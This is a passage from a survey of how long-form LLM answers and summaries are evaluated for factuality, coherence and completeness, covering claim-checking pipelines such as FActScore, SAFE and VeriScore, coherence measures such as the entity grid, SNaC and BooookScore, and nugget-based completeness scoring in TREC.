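The older summary datasets are still in use. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) tests LLMs as critics on Pagnoni and colleagues' data. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a language model, includes two of the six datasets that Laban and colleagues had collected, and asks the model whether the article directly supports the summary. It measures plain accuracy, whereas Laban and colleagues used balanced accuracy. In one of these datasets only about 10% of the summaries are faithful, so a model that always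 answered "no" would have an accuracy of about 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

The instruction given to the judge matters too, as Valjakka and colleagues' comparison of the faithfulness and factual rules showed.

### What changes when there is no article

A typical long answer has no source document, so the checker first has to decide where to look for evidence. Some error types still apply, since an answer can name the wrong person or date just as a summary can. But "out of article" errors can't be defined without a source article.

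Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, also decided against checking text sentence by sentence. About 40% of the ChatGPT sentences they examined mixed supported and unsupported information. If a whole sentence counts as unsupported because of one unsupported detail, a mostly accurate text can score as low as a mostly false one. In their example, two short biographies would both score 0 under that rule, although 66.7% of the facts in one and 10.0% of the facts in the other are supported.

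They therefore split each text into atomic claims and checked every claim separately. In symbols, factual precision is

f(y) = S(y) / |A(y)|

where A(y) is the list of claims in answer y and S(y) is the number of them that the chosen knowledge source supports. A system's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the questions it answers. The formula treats every claim as equally important. Min and colleagues also assumed that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions roughly hold there. They hold less well for a question about the causes of a war.

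*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check claims without assuming that sources agree. The checker first gives every claim a 0.5 probability of being true. It then estimates which passages support or contradict each claim and each other, gives reliable sources more weight, and calculates how likely each claim is to be true. A claim passes if the result is above 0.5. Conflicting passages therefore count against each other, so the verdict doesn't depend on which one a judge happens to rely on.

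### The claim-checking pipeline

Most checkers for long answers follow four stages. They split the answer into claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense by itself, retrieve evidence and label the claim. Consider this made-up answer to the question of why Venus is hotter than Mercury:

> Venus is farther from the Sun than Mercury, but it is hotter because its thick atmosphere traps heat. That atmosphere is mostly nitrogen. Picture a heavy blanket.

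| Claim after rewriting | Label |
|---|---|
| Venus is farther from the Sun than Mercury. | Supported |
| Venus is hotter than Mercury. | Supported |
| Venus has a thick atmosphere. | Supported |
| The atmosphere of Venus traps heat. | Supported |
| The atmosphere of Venus is mostly nitrogen. | Not supported (it is mostly carbon dioxide) |
| The atmosphere of Venus is like a heavy blanket. | Nothing to check |

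Rewriting replaces "it" and "that atmosphere" with names, since a search for "it traps heat" would find nothing useful. Precision is 4/6 (67%) if the checker counts the blanket as an unsupported claim and 4/5 (80%) if it leaves the blanket out. Because the same answer can get either score, scores from different pipelines are not directly comparable.

Three well-known pipelines handle the stages differently. Two of them are SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator; Wei and colleagues, 2024) and VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024).

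| Stage | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Extracts everything | Extracts everything, then drops claims judged irrelevant | Extracts only claims that evidence could settle |
| Make self-contained | No separate step | An LLM rewrites vague references | The extracting model also reads neighboring sentences |
| Find evidence | Wikipedia | Google, five searches per claim by default | Google, one search with up to ten results |
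| Label | An LLM reads the evidence | An LLM reads the evidence | An LLM reads the evidence |

In the original FActScore study, human annotators corrected claims that a language model had extracted from biographies of 183 people, and others labeled the claims against Wikipedia. This cost $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which searches the web, 71.5%. Perplexity still made errors despite searching, and its citations didn't help identify them. About 36% of its supported sentences had a citation, as did about 38% of its unsupported ones.

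Min and colleagues then automated the labeling with a program that retrieves Wikipedia passages and prompts a language model to label each claim true or false. Its estimate of a system's average score came within 2 percentage points of the score from human labels, but only with the right version for each system. The version that worked best for InstructGPT and ChatGPT was almost 10 points off for Perplexity.

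An average can also be accurate when many labels are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. ChatGPT labeled individual claims better than a smaller model did, but its averages were worse for two of the three systems because it mostly erred in one direction, by accepting unsupported claims.

SAFE adds web search, so it can handle subjects that Wikipedia covers poorly. Song, Kim and Iyyer criticized its claim extraction. SAFE extracted four overlapping claims from a statement that Longwood House is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world, starting with "Longwood House is a place." A single statement can therefore raise or lower the score four times. SAFE also extracted "3.2 is a number" and a writer's remark that a grandfather had assembled a TV.

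VeriScore instructs a model to extract only claims that describe one event or state and include every detail needed to identify it. The model receives one sentence at a time, along with up to three sentences before it and one after, plus the question if the task is question answering. Three raters compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time. VeriScore found 0.03 checkable claims per sentence in short stories and 1.71 in answers to Explain Like I'm Five questions. Its score, F1@K, combines factual precision with the number of supported claims.

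VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" if the search results either contradict it or are inconclusive. Song, Kim and Iyyer had people check 320 claims against the search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%, sometimes because a claim was too vague, such as one about an unnamed systematic review. A low score may therefore mean that an answer contains errors, or that evidence for its claims is hard to find.

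*VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster metric based on VeriScore. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore itself, run with GPT-5, as its main measure.

### Agreement with people who can search the web

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a checker called BAFE for an experiment on answer length. BAFE first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page does not support the claim, BAFE rewrites the claim to stand alone and runs one Google search.

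To test it, three people with full internet access judged 786 claims from biographies. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.77, and the majority verdict counted as correct.

| Checker | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

FActScore's 70% seems inconsistent with its small error in the original study. The two figures differ partly because the original one described averages, in which mistakes can cancel out. The people in that study also checked claims against Wikipedia, so they lacked the same information as the program. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which correctly stated that Taylor Hackford directed the film *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore marked the claim as unsupported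 because Flaherty's Wikipedia page does not mention it, although the film's own page confirms it.

SAFE searches five times for each claim but still agrees with people less often than BAFE does. Zhao and colleagues found that many of SAFE's search results were duplicates. They also argue that short excerpts from web pages often lack context and can mislead the model, while a full Wikipedia page gives more complete information.

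BAFE's advantage over SAFE is plausible, but the comparison comes from BAFE's developers and covers only biographies, the type of text that suits claim checking best. The agreement percentages are also not corrected for chance. Answers that explain causes are probably harder for all three checkers.

### What splitting loses

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFACT*, examined whether extracted claims keep the meaning they had in the answer. They ran SAFE's extractor on answers to 14 questions that users had asked chatbots, which produced 451 claims. Four annotators checked each claim and found 12.7% incomplete, meaning that the claim needed more context to convey what the answer meant. A claim counted as incomplete if even one annotator was highly confident that it was, so the figure may be an overestimate.

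Of the incomplete claims, 51% were missing a condition. For example, one answer said that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if people stopped wanting gold jewelry, but SAFE extracted only the claim that the price could fall that much. A search may well find evidence for or against this general claim instead of the one in the answer. Another 38% of the incomplete claims contained an unclear reference, and 6% left out one side of a comparison.

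Splitting answers into claims also lost links between statements. On average, an answer yielded 24.5 claims and lost 1.24 causal or temporal links. In the gold answer, the word "making" expressed a cause, but none of the extracted claims included it.

These links often contain the answer to a "why" question. Suppose the answer about Venus had been "Venus is hotter than Mercury because it spins slowly." The checker would extract two claims, that Venus is hotter than Mercury and that it spins slowly. Both are true, so the answer would score 100%, although its explanation is wrong. The checker therefore misses the discourse link errors that Pagnoni and colleagues had identified in summaries, because extracting the claims removes the links between them.

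Missing context can change the label a claim receives. When annotators restored the context and Liu and colleagues ran the check again, 24.9% of the repaired claims received a different label. Fewer claims were labelled as supported and more as contradicted, so the incomplete claims had made the answers look more accurate than they were. If the same rate applied to the first sample, about 3% of all claims would change label, which would barely affect an average score but could matter for a single answer. The true rate is uncertain because the repaired claims came from answers selected for having many incomplete claims.

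VeriFact, the pipeline that Liu and colleagues built in response, adds a repair step. Three LLMs look for incomplete claims and missing links, and an LLM rewrites anything that any of them flags. This catches more than 80% of the problems that people had found. On the answers selected for having many faults, the share of incomplete claims was 70.4% for FActScore, 56.7% for SAFE and 22.5% for VeriFact. FActScore has no step for making claims self-contained. Missing links per answer fell from 1.22 with SAFE to 0.76 with VeriFact. GPT-4o made these counts. The repair step takes extra LLM calls, which Liu and colleagues say may make the method too slow for real-time use.

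Claim length also matters. Another pipeline, VERIFY, extracted 18.5 fairly long claims per answer and lost only 0.51 links, while VeriFact extracted 32.3 shorter claims. A longer claim can keep its "because" or "if", but one wrong detail makes the whole claim fail, the problem that led Min and colleagues to split sentences.

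## How coherence is measured in summaries and in answers

Splitting an answer into claims removes the links between them, so checking the claims can't show whether the answer is coherent. To judge coherence, a person or a program has to read the sentences in order. Researchers first did this with summaries, well before machines could write fluent long answers.

### Contest judges and the entity grid

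From 2001, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a series of summarization contests, the Document Understanding Conference (DUC). By 2006 the task was very close to long-form question answering. Each system had to answer a complex question, such as what the theories about global warming are and how critics argue against them, in at most 250 words and using 25 news articles. Dang, in *Overview of DUC 2006*, lists five qualities that the assessors rated from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good):

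- Grammaticality, meaning no ungrammatical sentences or stray formatting.
- Non-redundancy, meaning no unnecessary repetition.
- Referential clarity, meaning that readers can tell who or what each pronoun and noun refers to.
- Focus, meaning that every sentence relates to the rest.
- Structure and coherence, meaning that the text builds from sentence to sentence and is not just a "heap of related information".

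The 34 competing systems did worst on structure and coherence, where the best of them averaged 3.28. A baseline program that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article averaged 4.22, presumably because a journalist had written those sentences to follow one another. The same program came second to last for content, so a text can be very coherent and still answer hardly any of the question.

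The assessors also gave each answer an overall score, and many did so by asking themselves how much they would pay for it. Dang estimated how much each quality counted toward these scores. Content counted most for nine of the ten assessors. The weight of structure and coherence ranged from about zero for one assessor to 0.53 for another, whose weight for content was only 0.20. One assessor judged all the answers to each question, so there is no way to tell from the contest whether two people would have given the same coherence score.

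Barzilay and Lapata (2008), in *Modeling Local Coherence*, automated the judgment. They started from an idea in linguistics, that a coherent text keeps returning to the same few people and things and tends to put them in prominent grammatical positions. Their entity grid records where each person or thing appears. Here is a short text modeled on one of theirs:

> The Justice Department is taking Microsoft to trial. Rivals accuse the company of buying into new markets. Microsoft also pressured Netscape over browsers.

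The program first groups different names for the same thing, so "Microsoft" and "the company" share a column. For each sentence, it then marks whether each entity is the subject (S), the object (O), in another role (X) or absent (–). If an entity appears twice in one sentence, only the more prominent role counts.

| Sentence | Department | Microsoft | Trial | Rivals | Markets | Netscape | Browsers |
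|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | O | X | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | – | O | – | S | X | – | – |
| 3 | – | S | – | – | – | O | X |

Each step down a column is a transition. Microsoft's column contains two, from O to O and from O to S. If the third sentence had been about a hurricane, the column would have ended in a gap (–). The whole grid has 14 transitions, and two of them go from S to –, meaning that the subject of one sentence is absent from the next, so that transition has a probability of 2/14, or 0.14. The probabilities of all the transition types represent the text as a list of numbers. A learning algorithm is then trained on pairs of texts, one more coherent than the other, and learns which transitions should raise a text's score.

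Barzilay and Lapata first tested whether the grid could distinguish an original text from a copy with its sentences shuffled. It was right 87% of the time for news stories about earthquakes and 90% for reports on aviation accidents, where guessing would give 50%. For a harder test, they had 177 volunteers rate the coherence of summaries from the 2003 DUC contest on a seven-point scale. The best version of the grid ranked 84% of 80 test pairs correctly. Some of these pairs compared a human summary with a machine one, which is probably an easy comparison.

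The grid only tracks which entities a text mentions and their roles. Rewriting a sentence so that it contradicts the one before it doesn't change the grid if the entities and roles stay the same.

### Naming the error

The volunteers in that study rated summaries of about five sentences. In *SNaC*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) wanted to judge summaries of whole books and films, which ran to 35 or 40 sentences. They first tried the usual method, asking three experienced crowdworkers to rate the overall coherence of 100 summaries from 1 to 5. Agreement between the raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.19, not far above chance. Crowdworkers had reached 0.48 on news summaries of about three sentences.

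Goyal and colleagues then had the judges go through each summary in segments of two to four sentences, with all the earlier text in view. The judges highlighted the words that caused a problem and chose the type of error from a list, instead of giving a rating. Four of the types concern coherence. In the table, the first and third examples come from a machine-written summary of *A Tale of Two Cities*, the second comes from a summary of a novel about a painter, and the last is made up.

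| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New character without introduction | A person appears with no background | Mr. Lorry explains something to Miss Manette, but readers don't know who he is. |
| Missing reference | The wording implies that readers already know about an event or object | The painter writes to Mrs. Morrison about "her husband's suicide", which is news to the reader. |
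| Abrupt scene transition | The story jumps | Miss Manette wants to travel to France. In the next passage, Mr. Darnay is on trial for treason. |
| Inconsistency | The text contradicts itself | A man dies and later posts a letter. |

The list also includes three types of language error: repetition, bad grammar and unclear pronouns. Goyal and colleagues included them so that workers could record bad writing separately. They found that unclear pronouns rarely stopped anyone from following the story.

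A segment counted as incoherent if it had at least one of the four coherence errors. On this yes-or-no question, alpha was 0.69 among crowdworkers and 0.90 among three experts, who were the researchers themselves. Several changes contributed to the increase from 0.19. The passages were shorter, the judgment had two outcomes instead of five, and the 11 crowdworkers had passed a qualification test and received individual feedback. Shorter passages and simpler choices don't explain the whole increase. News summaries are about as long as a segment, but alpha was only 0.49 when Goyal and colleagues converted the news ratings to yes or no.

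On which words were wrong and why, judges agreed just as well about new characters, but far less about the other three types of error:

| Error | Crowdworkers (alpha) | Experts (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| New character without introduction | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Abrupt scene transition | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Inconsistency | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Missing reference | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Agreement is low partly because two people may highlight slightly different words for the same error. Ignoring such differences raises the figures for missing references to 0.22 and 0.39, which is still low. Readers also need different amounts of background. In one summary, Gabriel Oak's reputation as a shepherd made it hard for him to find work. Only one of the three workers wondered why, although Goyal and colleagues thought it a fair question. Workers often missed real errors but seldom marked things that weren't errors, so the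 final dataset combines the marks of all three.

The study also compared each worker's overall rating of a summary with the errors that worker had marked in it. Ratings fell as language errors increased (a correlation of −0.34), and the correlation with coherence errors was slightly weaker (−0.26). Abrupt scene changes had almost no relation to the ratings, although they clearly separate machine summaries from human ones. These correlations are weak and differ little, but they suggest that someone who gives a long text one score for coherence is partly grading its grammar.

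Goyal and colleagues then used their labels to test automatic detectors. The entity grid did worse than every neural network they tried. A network trained on the labels was about as good as a single human judge at finding characters who appear without an introduction. The network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.80, and the judge's was 0.79. For missing references, both scored only about 0.2. Goyal and colleagues chose not to combine the errors into one score, because how much each error matters depends on what the reader wants from the text.

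### BooookScore

*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) produced a single score for coherence. The study used 100 books published within the previous year, so that GPT-4 was unlikely to have memorized summaries of them. The books were too long for GPT-4 to process at once, so it summarized them in one of two ways. In hierarchical merging, it summarized each chunk and then merged the summaries. In incremental updating, it went through the book in order, revising one running summary.

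Four proofreaders read the summaries without seeing the books. They highlighted anything confusing and wrote down their questions about it. Chang and colleagues then sorted the 1,193 highlighted passages into eight types of error and reported the number of errors per 100 sentences.

| Error type | Example of a proofreader's question | Updating | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | Who is this mysterious man? | 7.3 | 3.7 |
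| Event omission | What happened to Caeli, the target of the mission? | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Causal omission | Why would Callista know about the investigation? | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Discontinuity | Why the shift to Thea's perspective? | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Duplication | Why does the same information appear twice? | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Salience | What is the significance of this chase? | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Inconsistency | How can a mother and son marry? | 1.0 | 1.0 |
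| Language | Why "despite" her love, if love is why she is heartbroken? | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The SNaC list did not include causal omissions or salience errors. A causal omission is a missing or poorly explained reason, and a salience error is a detail that adds nothing to the main plot. In an answer to a "why" question, a causal omission could easily occur as a missing step in the explanation, and a salience error as padding.

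To compute the score, a program prompts GPT-4 once for every sentence in the summary. The prompt contains definitions of the eight errors, two summaries with every sentence already labeled, the full text of the new summary and the sentence to check. GPT-4 outputs either "No confusion" or a question and an error type. The score is the share of sentences without an error:

BooookScore(S) = (1/n) × Σ [LLM(E, S, sᵢ) = "No confusion"]

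Here S is the summary, n the number of its sentences, sᵢ the sentence under test and E the prompt. The bracket is 1 if the output is "No confusion" and 0 otherwise, so a summary with 3 faulty sentences out of 20 scores 85%. The score counts sentences rather than questions because one gap often leads to several questions. For example, a missing introduction can lead to both "Who is John?" and "Is he Lia's husband?" All errors count equally. Chang and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4 the whole summary at once, but it raised too many trivial questions.

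Chang and colleagues asked the proofreaders to check the errors that GPT-4 found. The proofreaders agreed with 78.2% of them, and with 79.7% of the errors that other proofreaders had found. This test measures only precision, and nobody checked how many errors GPT-4 missed. Agreement may also be inflated, because a pointed question can persuade a reader that a passage is confusing. More reassuringly, scores based on human marks were almost the same as those from GPT-4, at 82.1 against 82.4 for updating and 89.4 against 90.8 for merging. GPT-4 flagged more omissions than people did, but fewer repetitions and language errors.

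Chang and colleagues then scored five models, giving each the books in chunks of about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words):

| Model | Merging | Updating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4 | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 81.5 | 64.5 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 72.4 | unable to do it |

Merging produced more coherent summaries for every model, probably because its instructions are simpler. When Claude 2 received chunks of 88,000 tokens, it had to revise its running summary far less often, and its coherence score for updating rose from 78.6 to 90.9.

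Summaries with higher coherence scores were only slightly more popular. When the proofreaders compared GPT-4's two kinds of summary, they preferred the structure of the merged one in 59% of cases and that of the updated one in 35%. They preferred the updated one's level of detail by 83% to 11%. Overall, they preferred the merged one by only 54% to 44%, because some proofreaders accepted less coherence in return for more detail.

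### From stories to reports

*Leveraging Locality in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2022) adapted the SNaC list to summaries of US government reports. Like most of the texts people ask chatbots for, these reports have no characters or scenes, so the paper dropped the error for new characters and replaced scene changes with abrupt changes of topic. It also counted repetition as a coherence error. Missing references were often unexplained abbreviations, such as "PBM" for pharmacy benefit manager. One inconsistent summary gave the number of states as seven and then listed nine.

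Three of the researchers marked errors in 30 summaries from each of two systems, with an inter-annotator agreement (alpha) of 0.57. They found an average of 78.7 errors for one system and 64.7 for the other. About half of these were missing references, an error that evidently also occurs outside fiction.

The study also used an automatic score that estimates how likely each sentence is to follow the one before it. Human-written summaries of scientific papers scored 0.980, and the same summaries with their sentences in random order scored 0.954. Because shuffling lowered the score by only 0.026, the difference of 0.006 that the study reports between two systems is hard to interpret.

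### Which of two answers is more coherent

For answers, the main evidence is the 854 coherence comparisons that Xu and colleagues collected from WebGPT and Krishna and colleagues' study. Non-experts read a question and two answers and chose the more coherent answer. Usually only one person judged each pair, so there is no measure of agreement, and judges did not have to mark what was wrong with the losing answer.

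The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each rule or metric picked the same answer as the human judge. BERTScore compares an answer's meaning with that of a reference answer, RankGen estimates how well the answer follows from the question, and self-BLEU measures how varied the answer's wording is.

| Rule or metric | WebGPT, human against model | Krishna, human against model | Krishna, model against model |
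|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the human answer | 70 | 87 | – |
| Choose the longer answer | 38 | 62 | 49 |
| ROUGE | 54 | 46 | 48 |
| BERTScore | 62 | 39 | 69 |
| RankGen | 59 | 66 | 55 |
| Self-BLEU | 59 | 64 | 61 |

Knowing who wrote the answer was more useful than any metric. Xu and colleagues took this as a sign that the models of 2021 struggled to write coherent long answers. This fits reports from Krishna and colleagues' volunteers that parts of the machine answers repeated or contradicted each other. BERTScore was the best metric in two of the columns and did worse than guessing in the third.

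The 87% may partly reflect a general preference for the human answers, since judges in the same dataset also found them more factual 95% of the time. The WebGPT raters did distinguish coherence from factuality, finding the human answer more coherent 70% of the time but more factual only 52% of the time.

The rule can't compare two machine answers, which is now the usual comparison, and it probably works less well for recent models. Chang and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 already made few language errors.

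It is also unclear how far the lists of summary errors apply to answers. Goyal and colleagues tested their list only on stories. In stories that GPT-3 had written from scratch, they found almost no missing introductions or abrupt scene changes, and the main fault was repetition. Summarizers lose introductions when they compress a long source, whereas a model writing from scratch builds only on its own earlier sentences.

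By this reasoning, an answer that a model writes from memory should have fewer such gaps than one compiled from several documents. The DUC results are consistent with this, since the copied opening of a single article scored 4.70 for referential clarity, while the best system that combined articles scored 4.00. A filter that deletes doubtful claims from a finished answer could create the same kind of gap.

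Measures that learn from examples also have trouble with new kinds of text. When Barzilay and Lapata trained the entity grid on earthquake stories and tested it on accident reports, its accuracy dropped from 90% to 67%. The grid uses only patterns in how texts mention entities, not vocabulary, so even these patterns differ between genres.

### When missing content looks like incoherence

Three of BooookScore's eight error types are omissions, which make up 65% of the errors in updated summaries and 57% in merged ones. Coherence, as people mark it, therefore largely concerns missing information, as does completeness, but the two differ in who can notice what is missing.

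Suppose the answer about the seasons mentioned the height of the Sun but left out the longer days. If it continued with "Both effects warm the north", any reader would wonder what the other effect was, so the answer would be incoherent as well as incomplete. If it continued with "This warms the north", it would be coherent but incomplete, and only someone who knew the subject would realize that half of the explanation was missing.

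A writer can therefore raise a coherence score by leaving things out, since a summary that never mentions a character can't lose points for failing to introduce him. Claude 2 with 88,000-token chunks had one of the highest coherence scores, but Chang and colleagues found that it skipped important material from the beginning and middle of books. For a novel about several generations of an Indian family in Uganda, it omitted the first generation's entire story. Neither GPT-4 nor proofreaders working without the book could detect this omission. Any coherence score needs a separate check of what the text covers.

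When both coherence and completeness are scored, a gap that readers notice may count twice, once as an omission error and once as a missing fact. Adding the two scores then gives that gap more weight than one readers can't see.

### LLM judges

BooookScore uses an LLM to find specific errors. Having an LLM rate the whole text from 1 to 5 is more common and much cheaper, but Goyal and colleagues' crowdworkers hardly agreed with each other when they rated texts this way.

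In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, on news summaries that three experts had already rated. They compared each model's coherence ratings with the experts' median rating on 320 summaries. Agreement (alpha) was 0.50 for Gemma 3 and 0.59 for Qwen 3.5, lower than the agreement among the experts. The instructions defined coherence as sentences that connect logically, don't contradict each other and are easy to follow, so the rating also partly covers ease of understanding.

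On fluency, which is whether individual sentences are well formed, both models disagreed with the experts more than they would have by chance (alpha = −0.42 and −0.11). This may be because the instructions penalized formatting problems and all the summaries in the dataset were in lowercase.

Haldar and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict the experts' rating from a model's activations, the internal values it produces as it processes a text. They used the activations from just before the model gave its own rating. The classifier reached an alpha of 0.68 for coherence with both models, using 74 features of the activations for Gemma 3 and 57 for Qwen 3.5. The activations therefore contained more information about coherence than the models' ratings did.

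The classifier learned from 1,280 summaries with expert ratings, so part of the gain may come from learning how strict these particular experts were. Summaries of the same article, or from the same system, could also appear in both the training and the test data. The available descriptions of Gemma 3's features mention numbers and code, but nothing related to coherence. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which companies don't provide for closed models.

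*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) covers responses that interpret material for qualitative research, which are closer to long-form answers than news summaries are. The LLM judge's coherence score correlated at only 0.36 with people's coherence ratings, while its correctness and faithfulness scores both correlated with those ratings at 0.90. The coherence score correlated better, at 0.67, with people's combined rating of the responses, so the judge may have been scoring general quality rather than coherence. The reported significance levels imply that each correlation rests on only about five data points, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

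## How completeness is measured

A well-written answer can seem complete even when it leaves out half of its subject, so judges check it for completeness against a list of what a good answer contains. Methods differ in who writes the list, whether every item counts equally, and who checks the answer.

### Nuggets

In 2003 NIST scored something very similar to completeness, twenty years before Xu and colleagues treated completeness as something researchers had yet to evaluate in long answers. Their view was fair to the work on ELI5. NIST runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of contests for search systems. According to NIST's *Proceedings*, the 2003 question-answering contest scored three types of question separately: factoid, list and definition.

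A definition question, such as "What is the Cassini space probe?", needs an answer that collects several facts. NIST's assessors scored these answers in two steps:

1. An assessor wrote a list of nuggets. A nugget is a fact for which the assessor can decide, yes or no, whether an answer contains it. The assessor marked a nugget as vital if a good answer has to contain it. The others were okay, meaning welcome but not essential.
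2. The assessor read every system's answer and marked the nuggets it contained, whatever words it used.

Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005) reproduce the list for the Cassini question. One vital nugget is that Cassini is NASA's biggest and most complex interplanetary probe, and another is that its study mission lasts four years. The fact that NASA shared the project with the European and Italian space agencies is only an okay nugget. Another assessor could easily have swapped the labels on the last two.

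Recall counted only the vital nuggets. If a list has five vital nuggets and an answer contains three of them plus two okay ones, its recall is 3/5. Okay nuggets affected only precision, which was harder to measure because nobody had a good way to count all the information in an answer. Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* used length instead. An answer was allowed 100 characters for each nugget it contained, vital or okay, and lost precision if it was longer. The answer above could use 500 characters without a penalty.

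Voorhees found that people agreed well enough on the basic concepts in a definition to make recall worth computing. Length was a crude substitute for precision, but the scores still correlated with people's ratings of the definitions.

### Content units and key facts

The pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004 to evaluate summaries, reduces the influence of any single assessor. Several people summarize the same text, and judges identify content units, which are short pieces of information that appear in one or more of the summaries. Each unit's weight is the number of human summaries that contain it. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) trace these units back to TREC's nuggets in *The Great Nugget Recall*.

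Suppose four people summarize the same text. One unit appears in all four summaries, two units appear in three, and several appear in only one. Each unit's weight is the number of summaries that include it. A machine summary with three units, weighing 4, 3 and 1, has a total weight of 8. The best three units would weigh 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, so the summary scores 80%. Because the weights come from what several people chose to include, no one has to label any fact as vital. The drawback is that every text needs several human summaries.

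FineSurE, the LLM checker that Song and colleagues built to label errors in summaries, also measures completeness. It uses a list of key facts, short sentences that each carry one important piece of information and mention at most two or three people or things. An LLM receives the list and the numbered sentences of a summary. For each key fact, it decides whether the summary supports it and, if so, which sentences do. Two scores follow:

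Completeness(K, S) = |{k : (k, s) ∈ E}| / |K|

Conciseness(K, S) = |{s : (k, s) ∈ E}| / |S|

Completeness is the share of key facts that match at least one sentence of the summary, and conciseness is the share of sentences that match at least one key fact. In Song and colleagues' example, a three-sentence summary covers three of four key facts, so its completeness is 75%. Two of its sentences match a key fact, so its conciseness is about 67%. A long sentence that contains one key fact and a lot of padding still counts as concise.

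Song and colleagues tested the scores on news summaries for which people had already listed the key facts and marked which ones each summary contained. They measured how well several automatic scores correlated with the human completeness scores for single summaries:

| Method | Correlation with human completeness scores |
|---|---|
| FineSurE with key facts written by people | 0.69 |
| FineSurE with key facts written by GPT-4 | 0.57 |
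| ROUGE-1, which counts shared words | 0.48 |
| G-Eval, in which GPT-4 rates the whole summary | 0.31 |

GPT-4 was about as good as a person at deciding whether a summary contained a given key fact. Its agreement with the human labels (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.65, compared with 0.66 among three people. Its correlation with human scores fell when it also had to write the list of key facts. Part of that fall was inevitable because the human scores were based on the human list, but choosing key facts also seems to be harder than finding them in a summary.

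### Having an LLM write the list

TREC came back to nuggets in 2024 for a contest in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for documents and writes an answer from them. The 301 questions came from the logs of the search engine Bing, and answers could have up to 400 words. Writing a nugget list by hand took an assessor about two and a half hours per question. Pradeep and colleagues automated the work in four steps:

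1. An LLM selects the passages that are related to the question.
2. GPT-4o goes through these passages and keeps revising a list of up to 30 nuggets, each no longer than 12 words.
3. GPT-4o labels each nugget vital or okay, and a program keeps the 20 most important.
4. GPT-4o reads each answer and labels every nugget as supported, partially supported or not supported by it.

The main score is the share of vital nuggets that are fully supported, so partial support counts as zero. A second score is calculated the same way over all nuggets.

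One question was "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade". Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, print an answer to it and a list of 15 nuggets by GPT-4o. These are five of them, with the labels that GPT-4o gave the answer:

| Nugget | Importance | Label |
|---|---|---|
| African rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | Vital | Supported |
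| African rulers waged wars to capture more slaves | Vital | Not supported |
| African rulers exchanged slaves for firearms | Vital | Partially supported |
| African rulers' involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | Vital | Supported |
| African rulers' trade led to increased internal slavery | Okay | Partially supported |

The answer scores 2/4, or 50%, on these five nuggets. A person could reasonably have called the firearms nugget fully supported, because the answer lists guns among the goods the rulers received and says they exchanged captives for European goods that were often luxury items or weapons. That would raise the score to 75%. When GPT-4o and the assessors worked from the same lists, GPT-4o used the partial label for about 18% of nuggets, while the assessors used it for 4% to 7%.

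Some nuggets on the list also overlap. Another vital nugget is that African rulers captured slaves in raids and wars, so an answer that leaves out warfare loses credit twice.

Pradeep and colleagues compared the automatic scores with human ones for 45 sets of answers from the competing systems. For 36 questions, assessors spent about an hour per question editing nuggets that GPT-4o had drafted, then matched them to the answers by hand. Kendall's tau between the automatic and human rankings of the systems was 0.887. For 20 other questions, assessors wrote the nuggets from scratch, and tau was 0.727. The smaller number of questions explains part of the difference, since tau was 0.826 on a subset of 20 questions from the first group. The rest may be because the edited lists stayed close to GPT-4o's drafts.

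For individual questions, the two rankings agreed much less, with an average tau of 0.36 to 0.54 depending on the score and the group of questions. Agreement improved when people wrote or edited the list of nuggets and GPT-4o only did the matching. In the group with edited nuggets, the average tau per question rose from 0.49 to 0.66. This fits the FineSurE result that automating the matching reduces accuracy less than automating the writing of the list.

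Only one assessor handled each question, so the study can't show how much two assessors would have agreed. The scores also measure only recall, so an answer that contains every vital nugget could score 100% even if it also contains a dozen false statements.

### Reference facts from models and forums

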